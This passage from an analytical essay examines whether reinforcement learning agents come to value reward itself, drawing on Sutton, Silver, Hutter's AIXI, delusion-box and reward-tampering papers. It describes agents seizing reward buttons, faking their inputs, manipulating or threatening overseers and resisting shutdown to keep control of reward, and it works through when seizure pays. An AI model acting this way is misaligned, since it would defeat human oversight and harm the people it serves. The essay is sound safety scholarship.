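In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues include the hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the field. They want researchers to abandon the other two, the focus on environments and the view of learning as finding a solution, but to keep this one in a looser form. They say anyone who writes a reward function should know that doing so assumes the five axioms, and should be open to other ways of describing goals. They concede that "dogma" is a harsh name for something Sutton proposed as a hypothesis, but add that researchers often presuppose it.

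This gives the origin claim some support, since it shows that reinforcement learning researchers were used to treating every goal as a reward to maximize. But Abel and colleagues worry that a reward may fail to capture what a designer wants, not that the hypothesis describes agents that want reward.

Even when a suitable reward exists, a designer may not find it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) construct a three-state example in which the reward function slightly rewards an intermediate state as well as the real goal, and the policy that maximizes this reward stays in the intermediate state forever. The fault is in the reward function and would arise whether or not the policy pursued reward for its own sake.

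### Why claim B leaves claim D open

If B is true, a robot that cares only about trash and a robot that cares only about the button each maximize some reward, but D is true only of the robot that cares about the button. B gives no reason to expect training to produce one rather than the other.

If B is true, the supervisor can express the wish that the robot leave the button alone. She could define a reward of 1 for each item binned and −100 for each press by the robot's own arm. A policy that maximized this function would never press the button. She would still need a device to deliver the reward, and a robot might seize that device instead, but B concerns only whether a suitable function exists.

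Suppose B is false, perhaps because of the two-bag task. The supervisor can still train a robot to collect trash, because she can express that task as reward, and the robot may or may not come to seek button presses. A planning agent that engineers have built to maximize predicted presses will also still do so, no matter how many other goals cannot be written as reward.

Another counterexample from Abel and colleagues involves a robot that never leaves the kitchen and a supervisor who accepts it only if it would use a blue bag in the hall. No reward can favour a robot that would use the blue bag over one that would use a black bag, because neither ever enters the hall and both have the same return. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories. The assumption is reasonable for studying which goals a reward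 can express. But D depends on the kind of difference it excludes, between robots that behave alike throughout training and differently only when left alone with the button. To predict which robot we would get, we need a theory of how learning determines behaviour in situations outside training, and the reward hypothesis doesn't include one.

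## The claim that reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, May 2021), a paper by four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes a broader claim, claim C. It proposes that we can explain every ability that counts as part of intelligence as "subserving the maximisation of reward", which means that an agent has the ability because it helps to earn reward. Sutton is one of the four, and in a footnote they ask readers not to confuse this hypothesis with the reward hypothesis, claim B.

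The paper describes agents with foresight and social skill that pursue reward, so it seems a likely place for mainstream researchers to assert D.

### Abilities that a rich environment demands

The main example is a squirrel whose reward is relief from hunger. To keep hunger low, it has to recognize good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember where they are. It also has to bluff about the locations so that other animals don't steal the nuts. The squirrel doesn't need a separate goal for perception or memory, because it would go hungry without these abilities.

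AI researchers have usually given each ability its own problem, such as labelling photographs or parsing sentences. Silver and colleagues think a single goal explains more, both why an ability exists (an animal tells crocodiles from logs so as not to be eaten) and how abilities come to work together. They explain language the same way. An agent that understands a shouted warning avoids harm, and one that can negotiate for food eats more.

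Natural environments are so complex that an agent needs many abilities to do well in them. If reward measures how well an agent does, then any behaviour that earns the most reward must display those abilities. That step is nearly true by definition. The substantial claim is that earning ordinary rewards in ordinary environments requires the whole range of intelligence. Silver and colleagues grant that a designer can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance with a point for every correct sentence. They make the much stronger claim that the abilities appear as by-products of many different simple rewards.

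The best evidence in *Reward is Enough* comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games. Its reward in Go is 0 until the last move, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, shapes, tactics and endgames. AlphaZero learned all of these from the single reward, found new opening sequences, and learned a different set of skills when DeepMind applied the same method to chess. But a board game is a limited environment, and a 2025 McGill University lecture on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, calls the paper a thought experiment and acknowledges that most environments in reinforcement learning research are far from rich enough to test its claim.

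AlphaZero provides little evidence about D either. No move in Go changes how the program counts wins, so a system whose goal was to win would play the same way as one whose goal was to get a reward of 1.

Silver and colleagues add a conjecture about learning to their hypothesis. They expect that a powerful enough agent, learning by trial and error in a complex environment, would in practice become generally intelligent. They don't guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that someone could build environments in which learning fails. They also accept that some knowledge must be present from the start, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has learned anything. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if the conjecture is false, because high reward might require general intelligence even if no practical algorithm ever produced it.

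### Pebbles, kitchens and the missing discussion of safety

Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward may not matter much for developing intelligence, because many different rewards would call for similar abilities. They imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it might learn to classify pebbles, find its way to beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or build a corporation that collects them.

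If Silver and colleagues are right, an agent's intelligence is poor evidence that its designers chose a good reward. They don't draw this conclusion, and their paper doesn't discuss safety. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues point out how closely the pebble collector resembles the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment from the AI safety literature in which a superintelligent machine given the task of making paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. They are concerned that Silver and colleagues urge researchers to build general intelligence without acknowledging such dangers or suggesting a reward that would suit human interests.

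The danger in both stories is different from reward seizure. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips gains nothing from a counter that shows a false total. Every action listed for the pebble collector produces pebbles, and none involves the sensor that counts them. Making new pebbles would be specification gaming if the designer had wanted a clear beach, but it wouldn't tamper with the reward process.

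The paper's kitchen robot comes closer to claim E. Its reward measures cleanliness, "for example, as judged by occasional human inspection". Silver and colleagues credit the robot with enough social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess. A robot with that skill could presumably also manipulate the inspector, or hide the dirty pans before she arrives. Under the paper's definitions, the environment includes everything outside the decision-making program, even the source of the reward and any people nearby. Silver and colleagues also write that a good reward-maximizing agent "will harness any elements present in its environment". A reader who combines these statements and assumes a strong enough agent gets most of the way to E, but has to supply the last step. The paper does mention a "desire to manipulate the reward signal", but it attributes this desire to researchers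 who think that only a carefully designed reward could produce intelligence.

### What "maximizing reward" means in the paper

Whether the paper asserts D depends on which of at least three things it means by maximizing reward. Reward could be a selection pressure, so that learning keeps whatever behaviour happened to earn more of it. The agent could plan for reward, predicting it and choosing actions based on the prediction. Or the agent could value reward itself, so that a kitchen robot would let the kitchen go to ruin if that kept the signal high.

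Planning for reward is easy to confuse with valuing it, because both lead to the same behavior as long as the reward signal measures the right thing. A student may plan her revision around the marks for each question and still refuse a stolen answer sheet, because she wants to learn chemistry. Likewise, a robot could use predicted reward to guide its cleaning without preferring the reward to the cleaning. But if engineers build an agent that judges plans only by predicted reward, then planning for reward and valuing it are the same.

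The hypothesis needs only selection pressure. If earning the most reward requires certain abilities, an agent that earns it must display them, whatever the agent wants. Silver and colleagues say that they examine only the problem the agent has to solve, not the nature of the agent. They also count reproductive success as one possible reward signal that drove the emergence of natural intelligence, and most organisms have no idea of it.

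The text supports the view that some agents would plan, since Silver and colleagues mention methods that predict what the agent will observe and use those predictions to plan for reward. They list these alongside methods that adjust the policy directly, and they leave the choice between them to other researchers.

The only evidence that Silver and colleagues thought the agent would value reward is their wording. They say the kitchen robot's "singular goal" is to maximize a reward signal that measures cleanliness, but in the next sentence they describe it as maximizing cleanliness. Someone asserting D would have to choose between the two, because the robot that hides the pans gets a high reward while leaving the kitchen dirty. Silver and colleagues use them interchangeably, which suggests that they assumed the signal would work and had not considered what happens when it doesn't.

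*Reward is enough* weakens the separation between training and what comes after, because its agents keep adjusting their behaviour to improve their cumulative reward for as long as they exist. In the office example, by contrast, the supervisor could go home with the button and leave behind a fixed policy. If a robot that was still learning bumped into an unguarded button, it would learn from the result, and a robot that had cared only about trash could turn into one that presses buttons. So a person who expects AI to work this way has a reason to worry about reward seizure even without believing that the robot valued reward beforehand. That reason comes from continual learning and an exposed button, and the claim that reward is enough for intelligence adds little to it except that the robot would be clever.

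### One number or several

Most published criticism concerns other matters. Vamplew and colleagues, several of whom work on reinforcement learning with multiple objectives, accept that reward maximization can explain a good deal, but they deny that the reward can be a single number. They prefer a list of numbers, one for each objective, with a separate rule for trading off the objectives.

Part of their case is mathematical. Suppose the owner of a kitchen robot cares about cleanliness and quiet, each scored from 0 to 1. The robot can scrub loudly (1 for cleanliness, 0 for quiet), sit still (0 and 1), or do a modest job with little noise (0.4 and 0.4). If the reward is a weighted average with weight w on cleanliness, the three options earn

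w, 1 − w and 0.4

At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or more, so no weight makes the modest job the best option. But an owner who judges each evening by the worse of its two scores would prefer the modest job.

This example shows a fault in weighted averages, but a designer can avoid it and still use a single number by making the reward equal to the worse of the two scores, which gives 0, 0 and 0.4. Vamplew and colleagues raise a harder case, strict priorities. If any gain in safety, however small, outranks any gain in cleanliness, no single number can represent the preference. Such a preference violates Bowling and colleagues' continuity axiom.

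Both examples weaken the reward hypothesis more than they weaken claim C. Silver and colleagues' argument can hold even if some goals don't fit into one number, as long as some reward does and the environment is rich enough to demand intelligence.

Vamplew and colleagues go through the abilities one by one. They agree that a single reward number could be enough for knowledge, learning, imitation and the basic use of language. They doubt that it accounts for how people use language to persuade somebody while keeping that person's trust, or that it is enough for adapting to new tasks. An agent that has only ever seen a total reward has no basis for changing its behaviour when the total starts to count different things, whereas an agent that tracks cleanliness and noise separately can adjust almost at once. Silver and colleagues had defined generalization more narrowly, as coping with new situations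 in one continuing environment under one reward, so the two groups are partly arguing about different abilities. Silver and colleagues had also dismissed multiple objectives as a special case of the general problem. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, since a single number is a list of length one.

Vamplew and colleagues' discussion of biology is the part of their paper that matters most for D. They distinguish evolution, which optimizes for reproductive fitness, from the animals it produces, which pursue food, water, company and sex and need not represent reproduction as a goal. They also concede that an agent trained on a single number might develop several internal rewards, much as animals did, although they think it more practical to design them directly. Such an agent would pursue signals other than the one that trained it, which is what D denies.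 The group, made up largely of reinforcement learning researchers, drew this distinction in 2021, the year before Turner's essay.

Silver and colleagues also distinguish what a person works for from what evolution selected for. They suggest that fitness may explain what a baby's brain is like at birth, and that learning to maximize an "intrinsic" reward may explain how it becomes an adult brain. They don't ask whether the adult could, in turn, end up caring about something other than the intrinsic reward.

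Three members of the group, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, also made the argument about single numbers on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. One commenter agreed that a lack of interest in the details of reward signals doesn't help safety. This was again a complaint that researchers were careless about which reward to use.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the whole approach. He argues that reward maximization fails to explain knowledge, perception, language, evolution and several other things on the original list. He calls the attempt to explain them this way "reductio ad lucrum" and traces it to two older ideas, the economists' model of people as self-interested maximizers and the radical behaviourism of psychologists such as B. F. Skinner. Silver and colleagues cite work on rational choice and acknowledge that behaviourists had already treated language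 as a way to get reward. They add that their agents, unlike those of the behaviourists, can build and use internal states. If Glukhov is right about these origins, anyone who had read some economics or psychology could have met the idea that people work for reward without reading a reinforcement learning textbook.

### Sutton's account of the paper

In October 2021, the psychologist Stephen Hanson questioned Sutton about the paper in a conversation published as AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Hanson had expected more about the models an intelligent agent builds of its world. Sutton answered that these had no place in the paper: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." Reward specifies what the agent has to achieve, and trying to achieve it leads the agent to build a model.

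Sutton explained this with a distinction from the vision researcher David Marr, who separated what a system computes, and why, from the algorithm it uses and the hardware it runs on. Sutton places reinforcement learning at the level of what and why. This fits the view that "maximizes reward" describes the task and leaves open what happens inside a trained policy.

It also makes the claim weaker than its title suggests. Sutton told Hanson that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and that reward is a modern way to formulate a goal. So anything with a general ability to maximize reward is intelligent "almost by definition". Only the claim about pebbles and squirrels could turn out false, namely that one simple reward in a rich world would be enough to produce that ability.

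Elsewhere in the conversation, Sutton comes much nearer to D. He restates the reward hypothesis and applies it to human motives. People may say they want money, a big car, a house and good relationships, but he considers these "just part of getting reward". In his view, reward is our only goal, and when we seem to choose between goals, we are choosing between strategies for getting it. He suggests that people may just be very complicated reward maximizers, and he sees nothing demeaning in that. Hanson proposes that a future robot ought to feel a great sense of well-being as its value function rises, and Sutton agrees.

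These remarks go beyond the modest reading of the reward hypothesis, in which reward only has to describe a goal from outside. If a house matters to a person only as a way to get reward, she has a reason to take the reward without the house. Sutton doesn't say that she would do this, and he was speaking loosely in an interview. Still, his remarks give readers some basis for believing that a founder of the field thinks of intelligent beings as reward-seekers.

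Hanson ends with an experiment that tests this view. In the 1970s, researchers trained animals to press a lever for food, then put a bowl of the same food at the back of the cage. The animals mostly ignored the bowl and kept pressing. When the researchers locked the lever, the animals ate a little from the bowl, then went back to check whether the lever worked again. If food was the reward and pressing was only the means, they should have preferred the bowl.

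Sutton replied that we don't know what our rewards are, and that they probably include things like intrinsic motivation, such as the value we put on understanding the world. He would keep a single number as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he could. The reply may be right, but if we can add a reward for pressing the lever after we see the animal press it, then "the animal maximizes reward" fits both an animal that ignores the bowl and one that empties it. The statement then can't support a prediction that a machine would take the shortcut to its reward.

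### The exchange between Turner and Ngo

In August 2022, Turner discussed *Reward is enough* and its summary in a comment on an essay he had just published. In the essay, he had argued that reward is a training signal and need not become the trained agent's goal. He wrote in the comment that four prominent researchers had devoted a whole paper to agents that maximize reward and that, as far as he could see, nobody in the field had objected that trained agents don't do this. He took the lack of objections as proof that reinforcement learning researchers misunderstood reward.

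Ngo answered that the paper is consistent with reward not being the policy's target. Its claim is about the abilities that training on reward produces, and a person can accept it while thinking the trained policy aims at something else. He compared this to biology, where researchers can speak of fitness without supposing that any animal aims at it. In the wider discussion, Ngo said he had once made the mistake Turner described, but he thought fewer people were making it than Turner supposed, including in reinforcement learning.

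Turner then provisionally withdrew his comment, though he kept part of his criticism.

Ngo has the stronger argument about the hypothesis itself. It requires only selection pressure and does not address the nature of the agent, and Sutton had said much the same to Hanson ten months earlier. The silence was also weak evidence, because readers who took "maximizes reward" as a description of the problem would have had no more reason to object than readers who believed D. Vamplew and colleagues did object at length, though mostly to other things.

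Turner's complaint applies more to the paper's wording than to its argument. Silver and colleagues treat a signal that measures cleanliness as if it were cleanliness itself, and they describe agents throughout as pursuing reward. A biologist who wrote that a squirrel's singular goal was to maximize its fitness would expect colleagues to correct the claim. But the argument depends little on this wording. The subtitle of the 2025 McGill lecture offers "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better title, and almost everything in the paper would still hold with that change. For example, a squirrel needs a memory whether it wants nuts or relief from hunger.

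The exchange also shows how D can spread from one community to the other. Turner knew reinforcement learning well and was watching for this mistake, but he still first read the paper as an example of it. Readers with less background could easily have taken the paper as an expert endorsement of D.

But any such influence began in 2021. Silver and colleagues first submitted the paper to a journal in November 2020, and it appeared the following May, so it can't be the source of earlier predictions. Its critics could already describe the paperclip maximizer as infamous. Similarly, Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay on an "era of experience" and the reply by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, can't explain predictions made before 2025. These texts may have strengthened an existing expectation or given it a respectable citation, but people who held it earlier had some other reason to think that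 a capable agent would aim at reward.

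## Ideal agents that maximize reward by definition

One such reason comes from mathematics, where theorists have defined ideal agents that satisfy claim D by definition. The best known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He wanted to define an agent that would do as well as possible in any environment a computer program could simulate, without knowing in advance which environment it was in.

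### AIXI's equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes AIXI's choice of action in one line:

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The braces show what each symbol ranges over. At every step, AIXI takes an action a and receives an observation o, such as a camera image, and a reward r. The current step is k, and the agent's last step is m.

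The line is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that might be the true environment. Given a list of actions, it outputs the observations and rewards that would follow. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything AIXI has experienced so far and the possible future under consideration. Each program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI learns by dropping programs that have made a wrong prediction.

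AIXI maximizes the total in brackets, rₖ + … + rₘ, which is all the reward it will receive from now until the end of its life. The sums to the left of the brackets average this total over what AIXI might observe, and the maxima assume that it will choose the best action at every later step. The "arg max" at the front picks the action that begins the best plan.

The rewards in this bracket are numbers the agent receives as input, along with the camera image. If AIXI controlled the office robot, some of its programs would describe an office where putting trash in the bin brings reward, and others would describe one where pressing the button does. Both kinds fit the record as long as the supervisor presses the button for every item put in the bin and for nothing else. AIXI uses both kinds only to predict which actions bring reward.

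AIXI also has no equivalent of the updates that shape an ordinary policy, so reward never strengthens or weakens its habits. AIXI uses reward as evidence about the environment and as the quantity to maximize. Ngo's questions about the algorithm and the policy therefore have the same answer for AIXI.

Hutter included reward for the same reason as the supervisor in the office. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) explains that people will eventually be part of the agent's environment and want to "dictate what is good and what is wrong". This is claim A. The equation introduces claim D by making that instruction the agent's only criterion.

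No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter also defined a version limited to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. But its computing time grows with t · 2^l. With a limit of only 100 bits, the factor 2^l is about 10³⁰.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the theoretical upper bound of the Legg-Hutter score. That score defines an agent's intelligence as the total reward it can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. A robot that cared only about trash could score well in environments that reward binning it. But to get a perfect score, an agent would have to press the button in every environment where doing so brings more reward than binning trash.

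### When seizing the button pays

Suppose the office robot is a planning agent with an accurate model of the office. Tidying pays an average of 0.9 a step. Seizing the button takes 5 steps without reward and then pays 1 a step for as long as the robot runs. Over m steps, where m is at least 5, the two plans earn

tidying: 0.9m

seizing: m − 5

Tidying and seizing both earn 45 at m = 50, and seizing earns more when m is larger. A robot with 20 steps left earns 18 by tidying and 15 by seizing, so it tidies. With 1,000 steps left, it earns 900 by tidying and 995 by seizing. The robot's goal is the same in both cases, so we can infer little from good behaviour over a short horizon about what it would do over a long one.

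Discounting has a similar effect. If the robot runs forever and discounts later rewards by γ, seizing its reward gives a higher discounted total when γ⁵ is greater than 0.9, which means when γ is above about 0.979.

The robot may also doubt that the button works. Say it gives this a probability p, and a failed attempt costs it only the 5 steps, after which it goes back to tidying. Seizing is then worth trying if

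m > 45/p + 5

The robot needs 95 steps ahead of it to justify a test if p is one half, and 4,505 if p is 1 percent. So when a failed test loses little reward, even a very small p justifies testing if the robot has enough steps left. If failure means that the supervisor switches the robot off for good, testing is justified only when p(m − 5) exceeds 0.9m, and no lifetime is long enough for that unless p is above 0.9.

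As before, the robot would seize the button only if it knew what pressing the button itself would do, could reach the button and keep control of it, and planned far enough ahead, here more than 50 steps. It would also have to score plans by the reward it predicts it will receive. Engineers could instead have it score plans by the number of items its model predicts will be in the bin. Seizing the button would then score 0 however far ahead the robot planned, even if it knew exactly how the button worked.

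### Drugs and the delusion box

The closing discussion in Hutter's first report on AIXI doesn't mention that an agent might seize its own reward, but by 2003 he had added this possibility. He warned that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human teachers. He considered this a general problem of successful AI, not one specific to AIXI. If there were no people to manipulate, and reward depended on the condition of the robot's own body, AIXI might hack its reward feedback directly. Hutter expected it to resist, "just as most humans don't take hard drugs", because hacking the feedback was unlikely to help it survive in the long run.

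In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* that an agent with a false reward need not become worse at looking after itself, although the comparison with drugs assumes that it does. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the world, which the agent can program to change its own inputs. At first the box passes everything through unaltered. At each step the agent chooses an action in the world and a program for the box to run.

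Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents, all variants of AIXI that differ in what they maximize and in how they weigh the future:

- The reinforcement learning agent maximizes reward. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent wants to observe that it has reached some goal, as soon as possible. It uses the box if faking the right observations takes fewer steps than earning them.
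- The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next input correctly. It has the box output something trivial to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It doesn't keep using the box, because made-up inputs teach it nothing about the world behind them.

For the reinforcement learning agent, Ring and Orseau work out how sure it must be that the box exists. Let P be that probability and r̄ the average reward the agent expects without the box. Using the box is worth more than P per step. Leaving it alone is worth less than P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn a perfect 1 in every world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

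P > 1/(2 − r̄)

For a robot that gets a reward of 0.9 per step for tidying, that means about 91 percent confidence. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident. They call their results "statements" backed by "arguments", and don't claim to have proved them all rigorously.

The goal-seeking agent's result matters for claim E because this agent has no reward signal. It still fakes its observations, because its goal is defined by what it observes, such as a camera image of a full bin, and not by the bin itself. So replacing reward with a goal doesn't remove the problem if the goal refers to the agent's inputs. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent should instead apply its goal to its model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* notes that this requires an accurate model. It adds that an agent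 with a bad model, which might try to dry its hair with a pistol, has simpler problems than wireheading.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, they find that the best reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The box already guarantees it a reward of 1 at every step, so it can lose reward only if something changes its code. It can replace the reward and leave the rest of its input alone. Unlike a drug user, whose judgment suffers, it can therefore reason and see as well as before, and can use both abilities to protect its reward. In 2012, Hutter still thought AIXI would probably not take "drugs", but he referred readers to Ring and Orseau for the other view.

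### Corrupted and tampered reward

An agent that wanted to do what its designers meant could still go wrong, because it might not know which of its rewards to trust. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues including Hutter and Orseau, studies this problem. It gives each state a true reward, which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. A "corruption function" turns the true reward into the observed one. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

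They prove that without some assumption about how corruption works, no agent can be relied on to do well. For any world with rewards between 0 and 1, we can imagine a mirror world where each true reward is subtracted from 1, so 0.8 becomes 0.2, and the corruption changes to keep every observed reward the same. The agent can't tell which world it is in, so it acts the same way in both. If it collects 80 units of true reward over 100 steps in one, it collects 20 in the other. So if we measure policies by how far they fall short of an agent that knows the truth, every policy's worst case is at least half as bad as the worst policy's. For example, a robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes may be in a world where the cakes give a false reward.

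This theorem covers every policy, whatever the policy aims at, so it doesn't depend on D. Everitt and colleagues define one agent that maximizes expected true reward and another that maximizes expected observed reward. They call only the second "the RL agent", which makes D part of the term's meaning. They also show that even an agent that tries to correct for corruption can fail almost completely under assumptions meant to make its task easier.

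They propose two partial remedies. One is to let the agent learn about a state from somewhere else, for example by having the supervisor tell the robot the true reward for standing in the shower. The other is to weaken the agent's pursuit of the maximum observed reward. If 100 states have a high observed reward and only one is corrupt, an agent that picks among them at random will choose an uncorrupted state 99 times out of 100, while an agent that always picks the highest observed reward may choose the corrupt one.

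The 2019 paper *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, describes two ways an agent can interfere with its own reward. It can change the reward function, as the office robot would by rewriting the program that counts items in the bin, or it can change the information the function receives, as the robot would by holding a photograph of a full bin in front of the program's camera. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning agents will "often have an *instrumental goal*" to tamper, which sounds like a prediction about trained systems.

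Everitt and colleagues' definitions make the claim narrower. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. It doesn't need to want the event or even know about it. By this definition, a robot within reach of the button has an instrumental goal to press it, even if it has only ever learned a routine for collecting trash. In a footnote, they also say that they call any agent that optimizes a reward signal an RL agent. They set aside whether a learned model might pursue a goal of its own, which is the question D raises about trained policies.

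Everitt and colleagues offer a way to design agents with no incentive to tamper. In one method, the agent judges future states by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by replacing that function. The photograph trick still works because it fools the current function, so that problem needs its own solution. They conclude that the right combination of designs can remove both incentives, however capable the agent becomes. If so, E depends on which reward function the agent uses to judge its plans and what that function takes as input, and doesn't follow from building an agent that maximizes a reward function.

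### An agent that has to learn what its reward means

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne made the most explicit case for E in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent might conclude that its reward is the number on the display or whatever number the camera sees. Both theories predict the same reward until the agent puts paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If its reward goes to 1, the second theory was right, and the agent has found out how to get full reward whatever happens to the world.

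Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in this way, with catastrophic consequences, because to control its reward permanently it would have to stop people from taking back control. Their conclusion depends on six assumptions, some weaker than others.

They assume that the agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment. This is reasonable for an advanced agent but false for Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot, which perceives only its battery level.

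They also assume something like D, namely that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what it could gain by learning more. A planning agent satisfies this assumption by design, but a policy made of routines that once earned reward may not. The argument gives no reason to think that training would turn such a policy into a planner.

Another assumption is that the agent has no strong built-in bias toward the goal its designers had in mind. People could try to create such a bias, but it would have to be very strong. Suppose AIXI's shortest program for "trash brings reward" is ten bits shorter than its shortest program for "presses bring reward". AIXI would then assign the second hypothesis a probability of about 1 in 1,025. By the testing formula above, a robot with more than about 46,000 steps ahead of it would still benefit from a trip to the button.

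That calculation uses their assumption that an agent loses little by experimenting. In the office, a failed test uses up 5 steps. The supervisor could make the robot lose more by switching it off after any attempt, but she would have to notice the attempt and still be able to reach the switch.

The remaining two assumptions are about power. One is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything we couldn't conceivably rule out on theoretical grounds. The other is that an advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in a game if winning is possible. Both are hard to test, and how well they hold depends on the situation. A robot locked in a room with no network connection has few actions to choose from, and a chess master can lose to a beginner after giving up enough pieces at the start. People start out in control of the power supply and the building,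 and the law favors them. How much of this advantage would last against a far more capable opponent is a question about E, and most of the disagreement over it has little to do with reward.

### Whether AIXI resembles the systems people train

Turner accepts that AIXI would maximize reward but argues that training doesn't produce anything like AIXI, even in the limit. AIXI starts with a program for every computable environment, so it can work out that pressing the button gives reward before ever pressing it. More practice at tidying won't teach a trained robot what the button does, and training doesn't have to give the robot AIXI's criterion of maximizing reward.

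Hutter's own description of AIXI supports part of this objection. In 2012 he called it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm" and a gold standard for practical programs to aim at. Such a standard defines the best possible performance without predicting what engineers' methods will produce.

Some systems do plan, as AlphaZero does, and researchers have built working approximations of AIXI. Hutter reports that one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. This program plans for predicted reward, as AIXI does, so D is true of it by design.

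It did not seize its reward, but as with AlphaZero, ordinary moves in its games don't affect how the score is kept. In some other games, moves can affect scoring. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, which a capable enough agent might use to set its own score.

Planning agents therefore resemble AIXI in their criterion but usually not in what their models cover. A planner trained only on tidying might predict badly, or not at all, what happens when its arm touches the button. This protection weakens as its model improves, while its criterion stays the same. For a trained policy without a planner, a better understanding of the office makes seizure possible but gives it no new reason to pursue reward. Many real systems combine the two, with a planner that relies on learned estimates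 of value. How closely they resemble AIXI depends on how much of each decision comes from the planner's search and on what the estimates track.

### What these authors took from reinforcement learning

Hutter, Ring, Orseau and Everitt are hard to assign to one side of the origin claim because they use reinforcement learning's formalism and also publish on the safety of advanced agents. Several of them worked at DeepMind, where Silver and colleagues wrote *Reward is enough*. Shane Legg, who devised the intelligence score with Hutter, proofread Hutter's 2003 article and co-wrote the 2017 paper on corrupted reward. The score won an award from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

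Hutter's citations show fairly clearly that he could state the part of AIXI that makes D true without Sutton and Barto's textbook. His first report on AIXI, from 2000, doesn't cite the textbook, and it uses the word "credit" where later versions have "reward". Hutter describes maximizing the sum of future credit as the essence of sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions under uncertainty. For this he cites works on probability and game theory, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

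In December 2000, Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* cited Sutton and Barto for the idea that an agent without a fixed goal must learn from occasional reinforcement. It also cited their book among works on existing learning methods, which Hutter criticized as ad hoc or limited to narrow domains. By 2003 he was recommending the book as an introduction and listing it among his sources for decision theory. His *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes the work of von Neumann and Bellman as the basis of modern reinforcement learning. On this account, AIXI and Sutton and Barto's textbook both took the language of maximizing from that earlier work.

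Ring and Orseau's argument that agents would seize their own reward starts from Hutter's book on AIXI and their own earlier papers. None of the six works they cite is by Sutton and Barto. According to *Delusion Box*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had already reached the same conclusion, arguing that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

The two later papers cite Sutton and Barto for the formal framework and for the idea that an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. They cite other sources on wireheading. The 2017 paper cites Ring and Orseau, a page of Hutter's book and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The 2019 paper takes the idea of an instrumental goal from Bostrom and from Stephen Omohundro, another writer on AI risk, and uses the experiments on rats as an example.

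Hutter could have absorbed ideas he didn't cite, and he could have learned the field's language from sources other than Sutton and Barto's book. His first report cites a 1996 survey of reinforcement learning by Leslie Kaelbling, Andrew Moore and Michael Littman. Sutton and Barto later credited Littman with suggesting the reward hypothesis. In the survey, too, the agent's job is to maximize a long-run measure of reinforcement. Mainstream reinforcement learning may therefore have influenced AIXI from the start. But Hutter didn't need to misread anyone to arrive at D, because he was defining an agent and could give it any goal he chose.

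## Reward seizure in the writings on AI risk

Hutter was defining an agent, so he could choose its goal. Writers on AI risk predict how machines will behave once built, so they need a reason to expect those machines to pursue reward. Their reasons changed considerably between 2001 and 2022, and one of the earliest texts argues against the prediction.

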